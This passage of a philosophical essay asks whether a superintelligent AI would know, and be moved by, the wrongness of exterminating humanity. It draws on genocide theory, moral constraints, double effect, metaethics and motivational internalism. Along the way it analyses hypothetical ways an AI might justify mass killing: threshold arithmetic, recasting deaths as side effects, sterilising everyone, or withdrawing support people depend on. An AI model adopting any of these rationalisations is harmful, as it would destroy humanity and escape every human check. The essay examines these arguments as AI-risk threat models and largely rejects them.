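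Bedau also observed that wrongfulness is part of the meaning of "genocide", as it is of "murder" but not of "homicide", which can be justifiable. A justified genocide is therefore a contradiction in terms. So an AI could sincerely agree that genocide is always wrong and still ask whether its plan is genocide. To forbid the plan, one has to say what is wrong with it without relying on the word "genocide".

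### Three accounts of the wrong

The simplest account is that genocide is many murders, each of which violates the victim's claim not to be killed. This applies unchanged to omnicide, which would wrong eight billion people even though none would survive. It is harder to apply to acts that kill nobody. Lemkin thought "mass murder" was the wrong term for the Nazi sterilisation programmes, whose victims stayed alive while their people died out "through delayed action".

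Card argues that genocide does a harm that murder alone does not, the loss of "social vitality", meaning the relationships, within and between generations, that give people an identity and their lives a meaning. Someone who loses all of this undergoes social death, a term she takes from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Slaves had no socially recognised ties even to their parents and children, and those born into slavery could not inherit or pass on a culture. Nazi Germany likewise deprived Jews of citizenship, work, schools and property before it killed them. On Card's account the victims are individuals, but they can suffer this harm only as members of a group.

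The philosopher Laurence Thomas doubted that the Holocaust cut Jews off from their heritage in this way, because the central traditions of Judaism survived it. Card answers that a tradition can survive somewhere in the world even if a particular survivor can no longer take part in it. Many survivors had lost their whole families and villages, and some children hidden by Christian families never learned that they were Jewish. Her answer seems right, and it matters for an AI that expects to make amends by preserving human culture, because even a perfect archive of a language would not help its last speaker.

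Social death is harder to identify when everyone dies at once. Card faced a version of this problem with villagers whom German mobile killing units shot without warning. She argued that the villagers still suffered a sudden social death, since the killers took away all control over their lives and any chance to mourn, and that the murders were part of a plan to destroy Judaism. If an AI killed everyone painlessly in the same second, nobody would be humiliated or bereaved, and there might be no such plan. Card's final criterion would still cover this case, because she counts a mass murder as genocidal if its aim *or its reasonably foreseeable consequence* is to annihilate a group that contributes significantly to its members' identity. Omnicide annihilates every such group, so the paperclip maximiser commits genocide by this test, whatever a court would find.

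Lemkin emphasised a third loss. Each people makes contributions to civilisation that only it can make, so destroying a people impoverishes everyone else. Getty's *Cultural Genocide* quotes his early remark that a group's contribution to world culture "forms the wealth of all humanity". This gives Danes a strong reason to care about the fate of Armenians. But the reason weakens as the killing spreads, because fewer people are left to suffer the loss, and after omnicide there are none. Anyone who thinks the end of all music and literature would still be bad then must hold that music and literature have final value. The objection is then about value again, and an AI might answer it by composing better music.

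Another of Lemkin's arguments would still apply if everyone died. His draft for the 1946 resolution compared genocide to homicide, because genocide denies a whole group its right to exist just as homicide denies an individual the right to live. If humanity is a group with such a right, omnicide violates it. It is less clear who holds this right. When young people leave a dying village, the group can disappear without anyone wronging its members, and few would think those who left violated the village's right to exist. The right is most convincing as a right against forcible destruction, but such destruction is wrong mostly because of the claims of the individual members.

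### The last one per cent

Whether omnicide is worse than a massacre that leaves survivors depends on whether the end of the species matters in addition to the deaths. Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would probably say the opposite.

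In a population of 8 billion, a war that kills 99 per cent of people kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and this war is 99 times as great as the difference between this war and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that a stable population lasting another 10 million years would include about 500 trillion future people. If all their lives count, the war that kills everyone also prevents 500 trillion lives, over 60,000 for every person the first war kills.

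Torres sorts the possible views about an AI that kills everyone by distinguishing *going* extinct, which is an event, from *being* extinct, the condition that follows.

On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. The suffering and early deaths of 8 billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible, but the absence of people afterwards would not make it worse. If people freely stopped having children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres, who mostly accepts a view of this kind, adds that going extinct may involve extra suffering, because people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that it is not the end of the world. Instantaneous and painless extinction is an awkward case for these views. Most people think even a painless death harms the person who dies, and if so, such an extinction would be terrible. But followers of Epicurus deny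 that death harms anyone, and an AI that agreed with them could find nothing bad in it.

On further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad, because future happiness, art and science, or projects that many generations have shared would be lost. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". These views give the strongest objection to extinction, but the part about lost happiness depends on nothing replacing it, and an AI could offer to replace it by creating 500 trillion happy minds of its own.

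Pro-extinctionists, such as Benatar, think a world without people would be better than one with them, but they usually reject killing. Torres names a rare exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humans as a cancer on the living world and has called for someone to exterminate them with engineered pathogens. An AI could share the group's view of humanity but still reject killing, as most pro-extinctionists do. Only the belief that some ways of making the world better are wrong would then protect people.

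### Constraints on killing

A moral constraint is a rule against doing a certain kind of act even when doing it would bring about more good. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to transplant her organs into five others, even though this would save more lives. Constraints distinguish wrongness from badness here. An asteroid that killed everyone would be as bad for people as a massacre with the same death toll and suffering, but it would wrong nobody, because an asteroid is not an agent. Appealing to the wrongness of genocide therefore requires assuming that a superintelligence would be an agent that can do wrong, whereas appealing to the value of humanity does not.

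Constraints limit what each agent may do itself, just as respect for honesty rules out telling one lie even to prevent five. The surgeon may not commit one murder even if that is the only way to prevent five elsewhere. Critics find this irrational because, if killing is so terrible, less of it should be better. One reply is that each person has a claim against being killed, which does not go away because others have the same claim against other would-be killers. Killing someone to reduce the number of murders would treat that person as available for that purpose, which is incompatible with the constraint.

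An AI bound by this constraint may not exterminate people for the sake of a better world, however accurate its calculations, but the constraint does not require it to stop a second AI from exterminating them. An AI that would never kill might also design a successor without the constraint and leave the killing to it. A sensible constraint therefore has to cover what an agent knowingly brings about through its creations, and the more widely it does so, the more it resembles a requirement to promote survival.

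Few philosophers are comfortable with constraints that hold whatever the consequences. On threshold views, a constraint stops applying once enough is at stake, so one may, for example, kill an innocent person to save a million people but not to save five. Whether the constraint forbids a particular act then depends largely on how high the threshold is and what counts towards it.

Suppose that killing is permissible only if it produces at least a hundred times as much good as it destroys. The AI then may not replace living people with digital minds that would enjoy ten times as many good years, because the ratio is only ten to one. If it later found a way to run twenty times as many minds on the same resources, the ratio would rise to two hundred to one and people would lose their protection. A higher threshold helps if the Earth is all the AI would gain by killing people, because it could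 put its digital minds elsewhere and forgo one planet.

People might also be an obstacle to the whole project, however. Imagine that they have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the AI from creating the 10<sup>58</sup> digital people whom some estimates allow for. Leaving them alive would then cost 10<sup>46</sup> lives on average, more than 10<sup>36</sup> for each person now living. No threshold that anyone has in mind for ordinary cases would survive such numbers. (The paperclip maximiser cannot use this argument, since paperclips are not a moral good and no number of them would reach the threshold.)

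A defender of thresholds can reply that only preventing disaster counts towards them. Failing to create happy minds isn't a disaster for anyone, because those minds never exist. This is a good answer to replacement, but it may not stop a machine like Metzinger's, which aims to prevent suffering. The pain of all future generations might well count as a disaster worth preventing. Only an absolute constraint, or a threshold that no amount of future suffering can reach, would rule out genocide as a way to prevent it.

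### Side effects

A constraint on killing might cover every death an agent knowingly causes or only those it intends. The doctrine of double effect, which Card outlines because it bears on Stalin's famine, favours the narrower reading. An act with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible even if aiming at that effect would be wrong, but the act must not be wrong in itself, and the bad effect must not be the means to the agent's end. Catholic teaching uses the doctrine to permit removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which kills the fetus, while forbidding an abortion to save the mother's life.

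The usual statement of the doctrine also requires a proportionate reason. It therefore doesn't excuse the paperclip maximiser, because more paperclips don't justify eight billion deaths. The doctrine is less helpful against an AI with a serious moral purpose. If the AI took over the Earth's farmland and energy to support a vastly larger population of happy minds, people's deaths would be a side effect. The AI could claim that the good was proportionate, much as it could use a low threshold to justify intended killing.

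Card mentions a familiar objection, that one can redescribe an act until its worst effect is no longer the means. For example, a surgeon who performs an abortion might be said to aim only at removing the fetus, with its death as a consequence. An AI could likewise say that it aims only to obtain the carbon in people's bodies, and that its goal would be met just as well if they somehow went on living without it. Defenders of the doctrine generally answer that some effects are too close to what the agent intends to count as separate from it, and the death of someone whose body is taken apart is surely one of them. It is harder to say how close is too close, and a clever agent with an interest in the answer could argue about each of the many cases between dismantling people and dismantling the ozone layer.

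Card's own account of evil avoids much of this. She thinks a seriously culpable act is evil if the agent is willing to inflict intolerable harm on others, even if that harm isn't the agent's goal. An AI that judged itself by this standard would not treat an innocent goal as an excuse for such harm.

### What changes when wrongness replaces value

The great advantage of appealing to the wrongness of genocide is that it can forbid an AI to replace humanity even when doing so would produce more value, as the Kantian view does. It also forbids the AI to keep a small remnant of the species and treat everyone else as surplus.

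The disadvantage is that an AI could respect the constraint and still do nothing to help us. For example, it could let an asteroid hit Earth even if it could easily deflect it. Most moral theories that include constraints also include duties to help, but these are usually weaker and leave the agent some choice about whom to help and how much. Humanity's value, by contrast, gives an AI as much reason to deflect the asteroid as not to send one.

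The table applies both appeals, and the legal definition, to five things a superintelligence might do.

| What the AI does | Is it genocide in law? | Does it break a constraint on killing? | Does it offend against the value of humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts down and kills everyone | Doubtful, since humanity is not a listed group. Yes, if it targets a listed group as such | Yes | Yes, unless better successors could make up for the loss |
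| Uses the Earth's resources, so that everyone dies as a side effect | Probably not. Even if knowledge counts as intent, the doubt about the group remains | Yes, if the constraint covers deaths the AI knowingly causes. Under double effect, only if its reason is not proportionate | Yes, as much as deliberate extermination that destroys the same things |
| Sterilises everyone | The act matches Article II(d), but the doubt about the group remains | No, though it breaks a constraint against serious bodily harm | Yes for the species, less clearly for the individuals now alive |
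| Keeps 10,000 people and kills the rest | Yes, if it sets out to destroy particular peoples. Doubtful, if it chooses survivors at random | Yes, almost eight billion times | Yes for individuals, perhaps not for the species |
| Withdraws support on which people depend | Possibly under Article II(c), if it means them to die. The doubt about the group remains | Disputed, because it may count as letting people die | Yes, unless the support would do more good elsewhere |

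If an AI is able to wait, sterilising everyone is the obvious way round a constraint on killing. Nobody would die early, and in little more than a century there would be no people left. The legal definition of genocide comes closer to covering this than a rule against murder does, and the court found that Myanmar had imposed measures to prevent Rohingya births. Equivalence views condemn the assault on people's bodies and any misery the last generation suffers, but not the absence of people afterwards. On Card's account, the last generation would have nobody to pass a language, a craft or a religion on to, so as well as the chance to have children they would lose the half of social vitality that connects people with the future.

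The accounts diverge widely in the case of the 10,000 survivors. The AI would have killed 99.999875 per cent of humanity, but if the survivors could repopulate the Earth, a follower of Parfit might say that the worst had not happened. They might not be able to, since estimates of the smallest viable human population run from 150 to 40,000. In law, leaving survivors is no defence, because an intent to destroy a substantial part of a protected group is enough. The survivors might also be the clearest victims of social death. If the AI picked them at random, a people of 800,000 would have one member left on average, with nobody to talk to in their own language.

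Humanity would most need the AI to value it if the AI were considering withdrawing its support. Suppose people rely on a superintelligence to run their farms, power stations and hospitals, and one day it stops. Whether it has killed the people who die as a result seems to depend on how they came to rely on it. If it had taken over these systems and let the old skills and equipment disappear, stopping would be much like a pilot leaving the cockpit in mid-flight. If people had chosen to depend on it against its advice, and it had given them twenty years' notice, it would be hard to say that it had killed anyone, even if they failed to prepare and billions starved.

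## Whether a superintelligence would know these moral truths

Suppose that killing every human being is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about it. An AI could act on this truth only if it knew it. Premise 3 of the argument for restraint requires the AI to know that extermination is wrong, which is more than knowing that people call it wrong. A superintelligence would certainly know what people believe about killing. It would have read the Genocide Convention and the philosophers who discuss it, and it could predict better than any human which acts a given person would condemn. But it could know all this without believing that extermination is wrong, just as an anthropologist can learn everything a people believes about witches without coming to believe in witches.

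### From mathematics to morality

An AI that took over the world would have to know calculus and would surely know that nobody can be a married bachelor. Many philosophers call such facts non-natural, because they aren't part of the natural world that science studies. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that a mind able to discover non-natural facts about mathematics and about what is possible could also discover non-natural facts about morality.

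He thinks a moral blind spot would need a special explanation. Skill at achieving goals is only one part of general reasoning, and he sees no more reason to expect a superintelligence to have only that part than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. We can imagine a genius who rejects the theory of evolution, but nobody would predict that a superintelligence will reject it. He also sees a precedent in humans, who were shaped by natural selection to reproduce but used the general intelligence it gave them to discover truths unrelated to reproduction.

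An AI that isn't conscious would never have felt pain, so it might not understand what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that an AI capable of destroying the world may well have to be conscious, or could work out that pain is bad without feeling any. Failing that, it might try to become conscious to find out, as people might try an unfamiliar pleasure that aliens recommended. The second answer seems the most plausible. People who have never been in labour know that it hurts, although they have at least felt other pains.

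How well the comparison with mathematics works depends on what kind of facts moral facts are. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) surveys both naturalists, such as Philippa Foot, and non-naturalists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau. Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, broadly like facts about health, so people can learn them through observation and theory. Foot compared moral faults to defects in other living things. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, and a cruel person is similarly defective as a human being. A superintelligence would excel at biology and could easily learn all this. But on Foot's view the standard depends on the kind of creature one is, so it isn't obvious that cruelty would be a defect in an AI.

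Non-naturalists think that no observation could settle the basic moral questions. On their view, people answer them by reflection, either by understanding a claim well enough to see that it is true or by testing a principle against particular cases. Bentham's Bulldog has this kind of realism in mind.

### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue in *The moral fixed points* that some basic moral claims are conceptual truths, meaning that the concepts in them are enough to make them true, as with the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Their examples include the wrongness of humiliating others simply for pleasure and of slaughtering a fellow person for recreation. They think that someone who rejected one of these fixed points would be to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and that someone who rejected many would not really be thinking about morality at all. If they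 are right, an AI could learn the fixed points by fully understanding moral concepts, without needing a mysterious moral sense.

Genocide is not on their list, which they say is incomplete. As Bedau observed, wrongfulness is part of what "genocide" means, so "genocide is wrong" is true by definition, and an AI could not learn from it whether its own plans are wrong. The closest item on the list is that it is wrong to satisfy a mild desire if this requires killing many innocent people. A paperclip maximiser's desire is strong, but it seems just as certain that killing billions of innocent people for paperclips is wrong, however much one wants them, so this is a good candidate for a fixed point.

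Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add that the wrongness in question is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. An AI that planned to replace humanity with 80 billion happier minds could therefore accept every item on the list and still go ahead.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also limit the fixed points to "beings like us" in worlds like ours, meaning mortal, embodied beings who can feel pain and have some empathy. The limit excludes bizarre cases, such as a world where people come back to life soon after someone kills them, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are unsure whether there are any real exceptions and would drop the limit if there were none. An AI's victims would be beings like us, but the AI itself might not be, and a moral system for beings like us need not settle what an immortal program without empathy may do.

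Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that concepts alone cannot make anything wrong. They compare the fixed points with the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian might think this claim essential to Christianity, but since God's existence isn't a conceptual truth, the concepts guarantee at most that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, they think the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An AI could understand morality perfectly and accept this conditional claim, yet still doubt that anything is wrong.

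Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing of the world beyond the slaughter itself. Evers and Streumer answer with an "anti-moralist", who uses a rival concept to guide his conduct, just as we use wrongness to guide ours. He thinks it is wrong, in his sense, to *stop* a recreational slaughter. If having a concept were enough to make such claims true, his would be as true as ours. A paperclip maximiser might also have a rival concept, which applies to whatever reduces the number of paperclips. So to know that killing people is wrong, an AI would need both a mastery of moral concepts and some way of finding out that our concept of wrongness, rather than a rival, describes how things really are.

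### Evolution and the sealed envelope

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that moral realists can explain how even humans come to know moral truths. In 2006 she argued that natural selection has deeply shaped what people value. Creatures that looked after their young and returned favours left more descendants, and we now believe that parents should care for their children and that people should repay kindness. A realist could say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had led us to it. Or the realist could say that our ancestors did better because they grasped moral truths, but biologists can explain the same attitudes more simply by their usefulness, whether or not they are true.

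Bentham's Bulldog replies that selection gave people a general ability to reason, which they then used to work out morality. But moral reasoning has to start from some judgements about what matters, and Street argues that selection shaped those as well. Thomas Nagel goes further. Cuneo explains in *Dissolving the Debunker's Puzzle* that Nagel grants that his kind of moral realism conflicts with what evolutionary biology, as usually understood, implies about moral judgement, and concludes that this implication is incorrect. Few scientists would want to follow him. David Enoch argues more modestly that selection pushed us towards valuing survival, that survival is in fact good, and that our values therefore turned out roughly right. But this explains why our beliefs fit the truth only by assuming that selection happened to favour something good, which is also a coincidence.

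An AI would not have evolved by natural selection, but it would face the same problem. If it learned its moral intuitions from human writing, they would share any distortions that selection introduced into ours. If its training gave it different intuitions, it would need a reason to think that training had led it towards the moral truth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an "envelope bot", a robot whose purpose is to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope that nobody has opened. Its maker gave it a strong intuition that the instructions are to make helium, by a method that had nothing to do with the envelope. Once the robot learns where this intuition came from, it should stop trusting it. Thinking harder won't help, because that will only make its intuitions about helium more consistent. On the usual non-naturalist view, moral facts cause nothing in the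 natural world, so they have had no more influence on our moral feelings than the envelope has had on the robot's. If Carlsmith is right, a superintelligence would be no better placed than we are to know moral facts.

Perhaps the realist's best reply is that numbers cause nothing either, yet people know that there is no largest prime. Carlsmith answers that people believe this at least partly *because* it is true, even if "cause" is the wrong word for the connection. Realists can say the same about moral truths, but then they should predict that intelligent aliens would tend to agree with us about ethics, as they presumably would about primes, and that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would come to see that happiness is better than paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the second prediction is false. Anyone who accepts premise 3 on non-naturalist grounds has to think it true, and needs to explain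 how minds make contact with moral facts.

Naturalists have less trouble with the envelope, because suffering and death plainly affect what people believe. Their difficulty is showing that these natural facts are the moral ones, and that a mind that knew all about suffering would be mistaken not to count it as bad.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems now discover mathematical truths that people had failed to find for years. In an early case, in 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a larger set than any mathematicians knew. In 2024, the company's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

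Results like these support part of the analogy, since they show that a machine can discover new truths without doing experiments. They don't show that it could do so where nobody can check the answer. Lean can show a system which of its proofs are faulty, but no such program exists for ethics. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that even forecasters can practise on questions that will soon be resolved, whereas ethics never gets this kind of empirical feedback. Even if philosophers came to agree, they could all be mistaken.

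Mathematicians also mostly agree on where to start. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's 2023 post cites Euclid's parallel postulate, which seemed self-evident until mathematicians found equally consistent geometries without it. The commenter suggests that other minds might start from different moral axioms and reason from them just as well. Lean could check proofs in either kind of geometry, and it could also check proofs that start from a paperclip maximiser's axioms.

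In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but argues that they may still be knowable. People know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old and that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. He also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several superintelligences to form beliefs in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. Developers would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask that one about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this fails if good ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions.

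In a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, he gives his own estimate of "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He is less sure whether a superintelligence would be good at philosophy by default, and could see it going either way, because careful reasoning might only make mistaken starting points more consistent. For a paperclip maximiser, the default matters more than what people could build if they tried, because nobody set out to make it wise.

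Philosophers are also deeply divided on many important moral questions. It should be much easier to know that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. If moral realism is true, the 0.8 that the earlier illustration gave to premise 3 is reasonable for a truth this plain. Using 0.6 instead would lower the illustration's result from about 0.09 to 0.07. But 0.8 looks too high for the harder question of whether an AI may replace people with happier minds.

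A superintelligence might also inquire into ethics and never reach a conclusion it could act on. In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, Corabi (2017) thinks there is a realistic possibility that conflicts between the goals it might adopt would leave it unable to act, although he draws no firm conclusion. A superintelligence that could not act would not exterminate anyone, but doubt about ethics would not by itself stop it from acting, since it could keep pursuing a goal such as making paperclips while unsure whether people mattered.

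### Learning about people

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2020 that people learn ethics with the same abilities they use to learn everything else, not with a separate moral faculty. These abilities include building models of how the world works and imagining how things look to someone else. An AI that could negotiate with people or deceive them would need to understand what hurts them and what they think they owe one another, so it could hardly become that capable without learning a great deal of ethics.

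Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing. In his view, those values help the models focus on what is relevant, since any intelligence without values would have impossibly many possibilities to consider. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

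Heylighen is probably right that such models pick up human values, but a paperclip maximiser could also decide what is relevant by what affects paperclips. Entanglement is better evidence that an AI would know what people value than that it would know what is valuable. Human writing includes arguments for and against slavery and genocide, and an AI that learned from all of it would still have to judge which were right.

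### Whether an AI could question its own goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on two different ideas of intelligence. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has been given. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

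Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a machine can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but it cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. If the machine can look beyond the game and consider bank robbery, they see no reason why it could not also question its goal.

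Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any claim that we can, but that this doesn't mean it could conclude that the claim is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. He applies this to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so for that machine the claim is false. Such a machine also has to judge any alternative goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would normally be its current one.

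This is a good reply if "better" can only mean better by the agent's own standard, but moral realists deny that. On their view, the Go machine could find that killing everyone is wrong even though it would not make the machine lose any games. Häggström accepts that his argument would mostly fail if his "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true, and he admits that his appeal to a fixed final goal is somewhat circular. Müller and Cannon therefore have the stronger argument about what the machine could know, since a mind with such a broad view of the world could at least ask what is right. Häggström is more convincing about what the machine would do with the answer.

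### Educated perpetrators

If intelligence and education reliably brought moral knowledge, highly intelligent and educated people should rarely organise genocide. On 20 January 1942, 15 senior German officials met in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. More than half had doctorates, mostly in law, according to the historian Mark Roseman's book about the meeting.

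A few years later the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. The scores in his *Nuremberg Diary* (1947) run from 106, for the propagandist Julius Streicher, to 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. They average 128, which would be in roughly the top 3 per cent of the population. The tribunal acquitted Schacht but condemned to death Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had scored 141, and Hermann Göring, who had scored 138.

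Bentham's Bulldog quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-rate scholars who resented better colleagues. That may be true of the professors, and Gilbert's intelligence tests can't refute it because they didn't measure scholarship. But the scores do make it hard to believe that the regime's leaders were too dim to see what was wrong with mass murder.

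These cases don't show that intelligence makes no difference. The officials and defendants had risen to the top of a modern state, which usually takes some ability, so we would expect high scores whatever the link between intelligence and morality. Gilbert's test is also a rough measure, because he gave it in translation to prisoners facing possible execution. To find out whether more intelligent people are less likely to take part in genocide, researchers would have to compare participants with similar people who refused.

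It is also unclear whether these men lacked moral knowledge or the motivation to act on it. Some may have believed that the killing was right, which would count against premise 3. Others may have known that it was wrong and taken part anyway, which would count against the premises about motivation. The minutes of the Wannsee meeting use the euphemism "evacuation" to the east, which suggests that the officials knew how others would judge them but does not show what they thought themselves. Finally, the gap between a score of 106 and one of 143 is tiny compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. The history shows that high human intelligence does not guarantee moral insight and good conduct, but it is weak evidence about a mind far beyond the human range.

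### What people expect of a cleverer machine

Myers and Everett found in nine preregistered studies that people readily infer morality from intelligence. The later studies separated moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others. In the last study, they asked 365 people in Britain how a sudden leap in intelligence would change either an AI or a man. People who read about the AI expected both qualities to rise, competence (a standardised effect of 1.25) somewhat more than motivation (0.92). Those who read about the man expected much the same.

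The expectation about competence is fairly reasonable, since a more capable AI should be better at working out what people consider wrong. Participants went well beyond this by also expecting it to care more. They expected it to become both more trustworthy (0.78) and more dangerous (0.46).

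## Whether judging an act wrong moves an agent to refrain

A superintelligence's conclusion that killing every human being is wrong makes people safer only if it changes what the AI wants to do. We expect such conclusions to motivate human beings at least somewhat. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, imagines a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you persuade him that he morally ought to. He says he is glad to have that settled and sets off home to bed, explaining that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Most of us would be baffled and wonder whether he had really made up his mind. Philosophers disagree about whether such a friend is impossible or merely odd.

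### Internalism and externalism

*Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2014) formulates the simplest version of motivational internalism about wrongness as the claim that, necessarily, if a person judges that it is morally wrong for her to do something, she is at least to some extent motivated not to do it. The word "necessarily" extends the claim to every possible agent, including machines. But the claim covers only judgements about one's own acts, so an AI that thought killing was wrong for humans but not for itself could satisfy it without having any motive against killing.

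Many philosophers find the simple version too strong because of cases like one that Bromwich describes. A mother with postpartum depression firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby, but she feels so worthless that she can't bring herself to keep to regular feeds. Conditional internalism allows for such cases by holding that the judgement necessarily motivates, provided the person meets some further condition. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) lists three main candidates for the condition, which are being psychologically normal, being practically rational and being morally perceptive.

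It is hard to say what would count as psychologically normal for an AI, since a paperclip maximiser might be normal for its kind of mind. Practical rationality looks like a more promising condition because it could apply to any agent. On the philosopher Michael Smith's account, someone who judges an act right believes that she has reason to do it, so she is failing by her own standards if she remains unmoved. But a superintelligence might lack this kind of rationality. Defining a rational agent as one that does what it judges right would not help, because conditional internalism would then be true only by definition, a danger that Björklund and colleagues mention.

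Under defeasible internalism, other motives can also outweigh the moral one. Two colleagues who start an affair while believing it wrong to cheat on their partners may well feel some reluctance, but their desire for the affair is stronger. The depressed mother is different because her judgement seems to produce no motive.

Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which moves people to take the drug only if they want to be cured or think they ought to be. Externalists think moral judgements similarly move people because people also care about others, want to be good or want their neighbours to think well of them. These desires may be deeply rooted in human nature, so an externalist can agree that moral judgement is a very reliable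 guide to how people will act. But on this view, an AI without such desires could judge an act wrong and not be moved to refrain.

Smith thinks externalists cannot explain this reliability properly. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith argues that an externalist has to explain the change by a general desire to do whatever is right. He considers this desire a kind of fetish, because good people care directly about things like other people's welfare. Externalists have replied in many ways. Even if Smith is right, his evidence comes from good and strong-willed people, so we can't infer much from it about a mind that never had a good motive.

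Both sides also appeal to intuitions about people who seem to make moral judgements but not care. Strandberg and Björklund asked laypeople about such cases in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* and found little support for the best-known versions of internalism.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

If extermination is objectively wrong and a superintelligence would know it, simple internalism implies that the AI would have some motive to spare us.

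Häggström calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) had already raised moral realism as a difficulty for the standard theory of AI goals. He marvels at how benign the universe would be if the Tall Order held, because the universe's laws would not only permit intelligent arrangements of matter but also guarantee that all sufficiently intelligent ones strove towards the good. He can't rule this out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it.

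His version is stronger than the internalism defined above, because he wants moral knowledge to *compel* the agent to act, not just give it some motive. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found a view like this in Plato, whose philosopher-kings could have unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good would overrule any contrary inclination. A superintelligence that satisfied the Tall Order would be trustworthy for the same reason. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces overriding motivation.

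Weaker forms of internalism have many supporters. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Dung cites, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists favoured realism. Slightly fewer of them favoured internalism (41.18 per cent) than externalism (44.80 per cent). Among all 1,429 philosophers whose answers appear in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* (2020), 41.01 per cent favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism. In a comparison with the 2009 survey limited to similar departments, support for internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent, while support for externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent.

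Multiplying the metaethicists' shares for realism and internalism gives about 27 per cent who hold both views, assuming realists are as likely as the others to be internalists. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from 6.5 per cent, where everyone who doesn't accept realism is an internalist, to 41.2 per cent, where every internalist is a realist. If Dung is right that realists are more often externalists, the overlap is below 27 per cent. One good reason to expect this is that realists think moral judgements are beliefs, and many philosophers think beliefs alone can't move anyone. Someone who accepts both claims can easily stay consistent by giving up internalism.

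The LessWrong post *how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis* tried to count directly how many philosophers hold both realism and internalism, using the answers that respondents to the 2009 survey made public. About a third of those with clear views held both. The post treated the other two thirds as accepting the orthogonality thesis, but commenters pointed out that people can reject it on other grounds. One also suspected that many philosophers had only humans in mind when answering the internalism question, which seems right for the 2020 survey too. Many of the internalists in these surveys presumably also hold a conditional or defeasible version, so even an accurate count would overstate the support for what the Tall Order needs.

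### Dung's reply

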